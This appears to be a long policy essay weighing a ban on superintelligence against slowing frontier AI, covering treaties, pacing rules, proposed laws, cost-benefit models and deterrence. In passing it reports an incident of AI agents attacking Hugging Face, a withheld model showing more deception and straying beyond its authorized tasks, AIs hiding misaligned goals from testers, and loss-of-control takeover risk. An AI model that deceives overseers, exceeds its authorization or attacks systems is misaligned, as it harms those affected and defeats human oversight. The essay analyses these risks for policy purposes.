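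Hidden chips are another reason. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China kept 1.5% of its chips secret, it would need more than a decade to reach a decisive military advantage with them. A longer halt would give China that time. Training also requires fewer computers every year, so inspectors would eventually have to search for a few scattered machines. Astral Codex Ten adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics, and that their cumulative risk grows the longer the delay lasts.

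The group calls a full shutdown, such as Scher and colleagues' agreement, "Plan S". It would favor Plan S instead of Plan A if it thought the treaty would be stable and more capable AI would add danger without helping safety research much. It considers Plan A better if the treaty is fragile and researchers can safely use more capable AI. The group expects that even a good Plan S would plausibly collapse within a decade or so.

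But Plan A's agreement also has to last 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. If it collapsed, it could leave the world worse off than a failed halt would, because companies keep building data centers throughout. Kokotajlo says a race after a collapse might start with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters most to people who are not very pessimistic. If the risk of extinction was 10% and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a software explosion, Plan A's extra chips could cause the explosion the plan was supposed to postpone.

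The plan addresses this through "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its chips rather than lose them, and both would return to roughly where they started. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers on those terms. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be especially hard if the arrangement made economic sense. If the arrangement failed, though, the case for Plan A over Plan S would be much weaker.

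### What the United States could do alone

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not say that governments should use these tools to slow AI yet.

The Institute for Progress responded cautiously. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They worry about clumsy regulation and about rules that a few companies could use to entrench themselves.

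The AI Futures Project went much further within about a week. In *How to pace the US frontier*, it offers four options for the United States alone and would start with the simplest.

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers | That nobody is training models |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their chips |
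| Older models only | AI may assist AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier | Which model did the work, and whether the work was AI research |
| Risk ceiling | No company may run more than a 1% existential risk per month | Whether outside estimates stay below the limit |

The minimum shares would leave only 5% of a company's compute for improving capabilities, a large change even for a company that emphasizes safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, Anthropic recently devoted about 6% of its research compute to safety. The proposed 25% is a share of all compute, not just research compute.

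A company could try to pass off capability research as safety research, since the two often overlap. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. But companies might keep their best methods out of their safety experiments, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5% and working out the details before requiring more.

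The nine-month rule affects fast progress more than slow progress. If METR is right that AI's time horizon has been doubling every three to four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only a fifth to an eighth as long as the newest model can. If the doubling time were a year, the older model could handle tasks about 60% as long. People who doubt that self-improvement will be fast should therefore expect to lose little under the rule.

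The risk ceiling is the group's ideal in theory, since it restricts companies only when they are dangerous. But three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe (1 − 0.99⁵⁴, if the risks are independent). Over two and a half years, that chance would rise to about 60%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Because a fixed monthly ceiling permits more total risk the longer the slowdown lasts, a legislature that used this method would have to lower the ceiling over time or limit the total.

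How long the United States could slow down alone depends largely on its lead over China. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. The United States could therefore gain about a year by acting alone, while Plan A requires ten years.

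### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the faster progress that he attributes to recursive self-improvement. The other is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

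Amodei rejected a pause when people first proposed it in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models show both behaviors. He thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

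The essay proposes three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help them, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

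In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
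- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. The company could still use the model for safety work during the wait. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human intervention or understanding.

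### How the speed limit would be measured

The waiting period is easy to measure because an auditor only has to know when training ended. Deciding which models have to wait is much harder. The rule would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", but Amodei does not say how much greater. Models that each improve only slightly on the last could therefore avoid the wait. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that had already completed its wait, or by making every new model wait.

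Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the limit would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates generously assume that the limit started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, and Lifland stresses that both are very uncertain. The delays are short because the company's researchers would still have the previous model. At METR's recent doubling time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would leave them with models whose time horizons are roughly 30% to 50% shorter than the newest model's.

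A limit on capabilities, as in Amodei's fifth principle, needs a scale as well as a date. There are several candidates:

- An index such as Epoch AI's combines many tests into one score. The AI Futures Project suggests using one with some secret tests, so that companies can't train for them.
- OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei gave OpenAI credit for this yardstick. It is precise, but nobody knows which score corresponds to a dangerous ability.
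- Anthropic measures how many of its research tasks Claude leads, with people only supervising and giving general directions. The share rose from zero in February to about 26% in September. A version of Claude did the scoring before people checked the results, so a regulator would want an independent judge.
- Anthropic's own warning line is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. This comes closest to measuring speed itself, but METR's long investigation inside the company produced only a rough estimate of it.

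Amodei would leave the choice of thresholds to a qualified agency and proposes none himself. His fifth principle therefore can't be judged as it stands, because a low threshold would stop nearly all frontier training and a high one would stop nothing for years. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) makes the same complaint about pacing in general. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the details first.

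Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on research compute, while Lifland prefers the reverse. Auditors can count chips more reliably than they can measure ability, and training a model to underperform on a test doesn't change the chip count. A compute limit is also harder for a government to use against a company it dislikes. However, the AI Futures Project found that capping research at a constant share of compute mostly delays progress while models are still fairly weak, when a delay is least valuable.

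A rule against full self-improvement also appeals to some people who don't expect superintelligence soon. Narayanan doubts that automating more research tasks will produce an intelligence explosion, because people will still have to do the work that nobody can specify as a task. He welcomes this because it keeps people in control. But a closed loop without people could end that control, and he argues that regulating such loops is more practical than regulating superintelligence or setting compute thresholds. The skeptics and Amodei could therefore support the same rule while disagreeing about what would happen without it.

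### What companies and governments have done

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

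Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has temporarily stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that its safety measures can keep up. Withholding a model doesn't slow the growth of capabilities if the developer keeps using it to build the next one. ChinaTalk therefore doesn't count release delays as pacing, although they would slow Chinese developers by giving them fewer new models to copy.

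Two of Anthropic's other steps do affect development. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable, and it has postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. He estimates that postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks his model somewhat underestimates this second delay.

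Government action has so far focused on oversight. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Auditors could later enforce a speed limit, but the accord doesn't impose one. The White House has also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

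*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, explicitly addresses the rate of progress. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't take effect until mid-2028. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median forecast in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of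 2028.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Burnham warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these limits the speed of AI research, but a strict requirement for human oversight could do so if it forced research to wait for people to understand each step.

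### Whether slowing down reduces the danger

Miotti objects that all these plans do nothing about the risk of extinction, because superintelligence still arrives. He would be right if companies wasted the extra time, or if no amount of research could make superintelligence safe. In either case, a slowdown would give people more years to live but wouldn't make extinction less likely.

If alignment is difficult but possible, time matters a lot. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably be too little, because developers may have to stop and redo their work several times on the way to superintelligence. A capable AI with the wrong goals might also hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't just test a model and fix the problems they find. He thinks even a decade might not be enough for human researchers, but a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed could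 plausibly solve alignment in a few years.

In the example behind its risk ceiling, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI irreversibly takes over at 75% if development races ahead and about 40% if the United States alone regulates carefully. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. These are rough judgments, but if they are even approximately right, slowing down does reduce the risk. Supporters of a ban can still reply that no government should accept a 15% chance of catastrophe when it could refuse to build superintelligence.

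Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to settle on wrong answers and then build superintelligence anyway. He still calls the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down development, which he thinks could work.

Sanders wants to start with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI. Amodei answers that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would sacrifice its benefits. He also says that developers can make AI safe, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

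The AI Futures Project has moved closer to Sanders. In August its members disagreed about whether the United States should already be slowing AI aggressively. On December 1, Lifland wrote that the best course was to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate hard with China. If China was determined to race, he wrote, the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group still differs from Sanders over whether the ban on superintelligence should be permanent, but for the next few years both would stop the same work.

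In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts without argument that competent management will be enough. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic races toward superintelligence to set a good example, which leads others to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy because competitors adopt its safety practices.

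Another problem, which Mowshowitz raises in *Being Against Handoverism*, is that most plans for superintelligence, including Plan A, end with people giving up control to AI. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Around 2040 in Plan A, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to set policy. Someone could believe that the alignment research would succeed and still reject that arrangement. A slowdown gives the public time to debate it, but they would need a ban to refuse it.

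### The charge of self-interest

A market leader has a reason to want its competitors to slow down, and Anthropic was accused of acting on it in June 2026, when it asked for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026) quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who said the company wanted the government "to save us from... you". The AI researcher Gary Marcus called the request easy rhetoric before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* acknowledges the reason for cynicism but considers the company's leaders sincere because they have worried about out-of-control AI for years.

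The steps Anthropic took in November partly answer Marcus because they involve a real sacrifice. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could matter. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. But Lifland's estimates suggest that the effect on capabilities is small. Anthropic's shares were also up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though neither fact proves a motive.

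Whom a speed limit favors depends on how it is written. A rule that froze every company at its present level would protect the leaders. Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so others could catch up while the leaders waited. Plan A would help the companies further behind even more by requiring the leaders to publish their methods, and the AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading companies for that reason. A legislator who distrusts Anthropic can therefore support a speed limit if it also binds Anthropic, outsiders enforce it, and it places a lighter burden on smaller companies.

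### Whether a cap at expert level is a ban

Plan A's cap counts as a ban on superintelligence, even if it is temporary. Under the plan, nobody may build an AI above the level of top human experts between 2035 and 2039, and the cap can stay in place indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment by 2040. The group expects to lift the cap, but the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence asks for could also end.

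| Rule | What nobody may build | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | Superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe, and the public supports it |
| Plan A, 2035 to 2039 | AI above the level of top human experts | Alignment research has succeeded |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Models above a level that an agency sets | Safety and security have improved to match |
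| Amodei's waiting period | Nothing | Does not apply |

Amodei's thresholds amount to a ban too, if the agency sets one below superintelligence and refuses to let developers pass it without good evidence of safety. His waiting period doesn't amount to a ban, since a developer that waits 90 days after each model can still build superintelligence.

Plan A differs from MIRI's halt mainly in how close it lets developers get to superintelligence. The AI it permits would outperform the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Sanders-Casar bill would treat that AI as superintelligence because it would exceed human performance in most domains. It might fall just short of the Statement's definition, because it wouldn't be far ahead of everyone. Whether Plan A permits superintelligence in 2035 or postpones it until 2040 therefore depends on which definition a court applies.

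The safety margin is also very small. The scenario forecasts that if development were unrestricted, AI would go from this level to superintelligence in only two months. METR's review of Anthropic's July models took longer than that to appear, so inspectors using today's methods would be too late. Plan A relies on constant monitoring of nearly all chips to compensate. If that monitoring were inadequate, governments would have to hold the cap at a lower level, which would make the plan more like MIRI's.

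A legislature can slow AI for a while without deciding whether to forbid superintelligence. The question comes up if capabilities reach the planned limit before the safety research is finished. If the law then lets developers continue, Miotti's objection applies in full. If it makes them wait for evidence that superintelligence would be safe, it bans superintelligence until that evidence exists, and the drafters need to specify who judges the evidence and what happens if it never comes.

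## Weigh what each policy costs, including doing neither

A law that makes developers wait for evidence of safety also makes everyone else wait for whatever superintelligence would have brought them. To estimate what a ban or a slowdown gives up, a legislature has to separate three kinds of benefit:

- benefits from models that already exist but that people use little
- benefits from better models that would still be below the forbidden level
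- benefits that only superintelligence could bring, such as, perhaps, a cure for aging

| Policy | Existing models | Better models below the line | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban plus halt | Kept, except where inspectors can't verify the chips | Lost until the halt ends | Postponed |
| Ban with a thin safety margin | Kept | Mostly kept | Postponed |
| Slowdown without a ban | Kept | Arrive later | Arrives later |
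| Neither | Kept | Arrive soonest | Arrives soonest, with the least preparation |

Opponents who say a ban would take away today's coding assistants are therefore usually mistaken, because people would keep them. The Sanders-Casar bill is an exception, because its precursor list could outlaw the leading models already in use.

### What existing models can still add

Many people make little use of the AI they already have. Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* reports a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, but only a quarter did so daily. Among employed adults, 38% used them for work.

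Anthropic estimated from conversations with Claude that the model sped up individual tasks by about 80%. If wider use brought the same speedup across the economy, models of that generation could add 1.8% a year to American labor productivity for a decade, which compounds to about 20%. The estimate doesn't account for the time people spend checking Claude's work or how quickly firms adopt AI, so it shows what is possible rather than predicting what will happen.

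Scientists already use AI heavily, but having to check its output limits the gains. In a survey of 251 scientists, reported in UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, respondents estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, but about 45% had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. As AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck can move to later ones, such as testing and checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

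This reduces the benefits lost to a halt, at least at first. If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and already receives 30, a model that supplies 100 doesn't help much unless it also picks better ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, the hard part is choosing what to test, by weighing how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much it would reduce uncertainty. A more capable model might choose better, and a more reliable one would need less checking.

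The losses from a halt would also vary by field. Computers can check many results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that such fields will speed up first. Under a halt, they would lose discoveries almost immediately. Results in medicine take longer to check because patients have to enroll in a trial and take the drug. The same paper suggests that AI could speed up enrollment by matching patients with trials, which may not require a model better than today's.

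### A break-even calculation

A delay is worth its cost if

Δ*p* × *V* > *D* × *B*

where *D* is the number of years of delay and *B* is the benefit lost each year. *V* is what a catastrophe would destroy, and Δ*p* is how much the delay lowers the chance of one.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for Anthropic's 1.8%. The unit is one year of the world's present economic output. Suppose existing models would add 1.8% a year to output, and better models below the line would raise this to 2.6%. A ten-year halt would then cost 0.008 units in its first year and nearly 0.1 in its tenth, for a total of about 0.5.

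If a catastrophe would destroy 50 years of output, the halt, which costs half a year of output, breaks even when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point (0.5 / 50). If it lowers the chance by five points, the net benefit is 2 years of output. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input, with its starting value | Low value | Net benefit | High value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
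| Years of delay (10) | 2 | +2.4 | 30 | +1.0 |
| Yearly benefit lost (0.05) | 0.01 | +2.4 | 1 | −7.5 |
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe (5 points) | 0 | −0.5 | 35 points | +17 |
| Value destroyed (50) | 20 | +0.5 | 5,000 | +249.5 |

The value destroyed affects the size of the result most, because it can be enormous if you count future generations. But only the yearly benefit and the fall in risk can change whether the halt is a good policy. The fall in risk matters more, both because the halt is a bad policy if that fall is zero, however terrible the catastrophe would be, and because informed people disagree widely about it. The AI Futures Project's guesses for careful American regulation imply a fall of 35 points, while Miotti thinks a slowdown without a ban achieves nothing.

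A yearly benefit of 1 represents a superintelligence that doubles the world's output as soon as it arrives. A catastrophe would then destroy a doubled economy too, so *V* should rise to 100, which changes the result from −7.5 to −5. More generally, if superintelligence would add *b* times present output, the break-even fall in risk is

*D* × *b* / (50 × (1 + *b*))

For a ten-year delay, this approaches but never exceeds 20 points, however large *b* is. The promise of superintelligence can therefore justify rejecting a delay that makes AI slightly safer, but not one that makes it much safer.

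### Bostrom's case against a long delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life instead of output, and considers only people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a controllable superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse aging. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with an otherwise fatal illness.

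In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This startling figure depends on the cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

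The simple model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom's results are more cautious when people can wait for it to become safer. Years lived before the launch count for little in his model, so the rule is roughly to keep waiting as long as

yearly fall in risk > *m* × (1 − *p*)

where *m* is the share of people who die each year and *p* is the current chance of catastrophe. He sets *m* at 1/40, or 2.5%. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, another year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 2 points.

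In Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually less than ten years. He often favors moving quickly until AGI is ready and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers should make the fastest safety progress once they can study the real system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Never launching is best in the model only if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

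The model overstates the harm of a short wait. It gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day). At the real death rate, a wait is worthwhile if it lowers a 20% risk by about 0.6 percentage points a year, less than a third of the reduction the model requires.

The larger objection is that many supporters of a ban also care about people who aren't born yet, and extinction would mean those people never live. Bostrom says in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the question of how to minimize existential risk, and that an overall judgment would have to include factors he left out.

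One of his results helps the case for a ban. If people expected medicine to slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths during a 50-year wait than in ten years at present death rates. A ban that actually let medical AI advance could therefore become less harmful over time. Until then, it would most harm people who are old, sick or poor, since they have the most to gain from an early launch.

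### Whether a ban would redirect work or discourage it

A ban on superintelligence might speed up other technology by freeing money, chips and engineers. There is some evidence that resources shift this way. When OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models in August 2026, the displaced computing power went to the nearest work that was still permitted, which was more AI research. Under a halt, the nearest permitted work would be running existing models for customers and building specialized ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes one specialized model, Aardvark Weather, which replaced the whole process of numerical weather prediction. Improving such a system wouldn't bring anyone much closer to superintelligence.

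Investors are less likely to stay than engineers. Some fund data centers because they hope for AI that can do nearly all human work, and without that hope they might invest in something else, such as apartment buildings. Specialized products would also lose an easy source of improvement. Forecasting companies, for example, can now get better forecasts just by waiting for the next general model. Redirected effort would help most with adoption and narrow scientific systems, and least with products that need a stronger general model.

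A ban could also discourage work that it permits. Under the British draft, developers could face life in prison but have no way to get approval in advance. A university's lawyers might well advise against training a large model for chemistry. Drafters can reduce this effect with a published list of permitted work, written approvals that protect the recipient from prosecution, and a deadline for the regulator to answer requests.

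### Nuclear power and other precedents

American nuclear power shows that regulation can hold back a technology far more than its terms require. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. Congress never banned nuclear power, but regulation tightened and costs rose. No reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered service until 2023, and nuclear power has supplied only about a fifth of American electricity since the late 1980s. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented.

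Supporters of a ban can draw encouragement from the same history. The American nuclear industry nearly stopped building reactors for 45 years while the rest of the economy grew. Existing reactors kept running, much as existing models would under MIRI's treaty. The American rules also seem to have slowed reactor research in other countries, where they didn't apply.

The comparison is weak in other respects. A country without reactors could get the same electricity from coal or gas, but nothing else would replace a general AI that speeds up research in every field. Reactors take years to build and are hard to hide, whereas a thief can copy a finished model onto a few disks. An extra power station also doesn't give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals.

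Biological weapons are closer to AI in that last respect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret program. Restraint has worked better for gene-edited babies, which offer a government little advantage. After a scientist announced the first ones in 2018, China imprisoned him. A secret AI project could offer a government at least as much advantage as the Soviet program did, so the precedents support a ban with inspections much more than one that relies on signatures.

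### Rivalry with China

President Trump argues against slowing AI development because a rival may not slow down. In September 2026 he said that "a lot of negative forces" were exaggerating problems that would never occur, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). He also argued that winning would help the United States deal with the risks, as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports. The idea behind this is reasonable, since the leading country can set standards for others and use some of its lead to work on safety without falling behind.

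In the break-even calculation, rivalry affects the fall in risk, the input that matters most. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American superintelligence carries a 20% chance of catastrophe if developers build it now and 10% after a careful delay, while a rival's would carry 30%. If *q* is the chance that the delay lets the rival finish first, the total risk after the delay is

10% + 20% × *q*

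The delay helps only if *q* is below one half. For a one-year delay, *q* may be small, since China would need about a year to catch up. For a unilateral ten-year delay, *q* would probably be close to 1.

China's reaction to Amodei's first essay shows how hard a joint delay could be to arrange. He had asked for both a global slowdown and continued limits on selling China the most advanced chips. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

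Both objections were about the terms. The ministry also said that all parties should work together on AI, and a senior Chinese security official had warned the day before about AI in the hands of hostile forces. The episode is good evidence that China won't slow down in exchange for staying behind, but weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally, as MIRI's treaty and Plan A would.

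Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins" is also true only if the winner can control what it has built. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang doubt that it could in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They think a country that let AI run AI research at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, would very probably lose control of the AI.

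An AI race could nevertheless persuade officials to accept a greater than 10% chance of disaster rather than let a rival win. Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have accepted a risk of at most three in a million.

They don't trust a moratorium either. Armed forces want exactly the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This objection is strong against a voluntary pause but weaker against a treaty that monitors chips. Even so, MIRI itself doubts that inspectors could reliably find the smallest clusters.

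### Product rules, resilience and optionality

People who reject both a ban and a slowdown offer several alternatives. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favors "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and helps industry set voluntary standards. Ordinary product regulation already covers a good deal. If an AI misreads a scan, the patient can sue, which gives the hospital and the developer a reason to be careful. Lawsuits are much less useful against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns. Winter and Bullock add that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so people who want no new rules for AI usually assume it won't become that powerful.

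Resilience means making society harder to damage, whoever attacks it. Narayanan and Kapoor make it the center of their policy, and the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin proposes something similar under the name "defensive acceleration". A government could pay to repair the software that hospitals and power grids depend on, and require companies that sell custom DNA to check orders for known pathogens. These measures need no treaty and would be worth having under any of the four policies. But replacing old hospital software can take years, while AI's hacking ability has been improving within months. Defenders also prepare for attacks they can imagine, so they would be poorly prepared for an opponent much more intelligent than they are.

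Winter and Bullock propose *radical optionality*, under which a government avoids heavy regulation now but spends almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. The preparations would include:

- confidential reports from developers to the government, and public versions without trade secrets
- independent audits
- protection for employees who report dangers, even if no one has broken a law
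- government testing of frontier models
- rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs

Winter and Bullock argue that these measures would barely slow innovation. Under a federal reporting rule proposed during Joe Biden's presidency, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. They would also let agencies update definitions, because numbers in statutes become outdated. For example, a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the world's best models.

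Their political argument has held up fairly well. They wrote in April 2026 that neither a treaty against frontier AI nor a freeze on data centers had a realistic chance of becoming law soon, and the Sanders-Casar bill was still in committee in November. They also wanted outside auditors, and six companies have since included them in their promises to the White House.

The plan's weakness is its timing. Winter and Bullock would regulate once the need becomes clear, but development may give no clear signal before superintelligence, and a fixed limit on computing power permits more capable models every year. A government that waits could be well informed but too late to stop much. It could reduce this danger by choosing a trigger beforehand. For example, frontier training could stop automatically when auditors find that AI can run AI research alone. That would turn optionality into a ban with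 a safety margin. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules of this general kind, though they oppose a ban today.

### Stopping a rival without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues think countries could prevent one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival that built a superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. Either way, its competitors would have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that knows this has less reason to start one.

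The threats would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a rival was building, and hackers or insiders could then secretly sabotage a training run. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, followed by missile strikes on the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think fully protecting a large project is impractical, because burying a data center would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep a conflict limited, they want countries to build data centers far from cities, make the steps of escalation clear to one another and allow inspections.

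*Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the balance would be stable. It argues that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain. A government would then have to choose between risking a war and letting its rival continue. Sabotage would also have to come in time, and foreign spies would probably take longer to judge a rival's progress than METR took when Anthropic invited it in.

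Deterrence has the same purpose as a ban, but uses force instead of law. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to compete hard in ordinary AI and stop only the projects that threaten everyone else, which resembles ControlAI's policy. Deterrence therefore also needs a forbidden level and a safety margin. If the United States considered automated AI research acceptable but China considered it an attempt at domination, China might attack an American project. To prevent that, the two governments would have to agree in advance on what neither may build, and allow enough inspection to show that neither is building it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to push countries toward such inspections, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.
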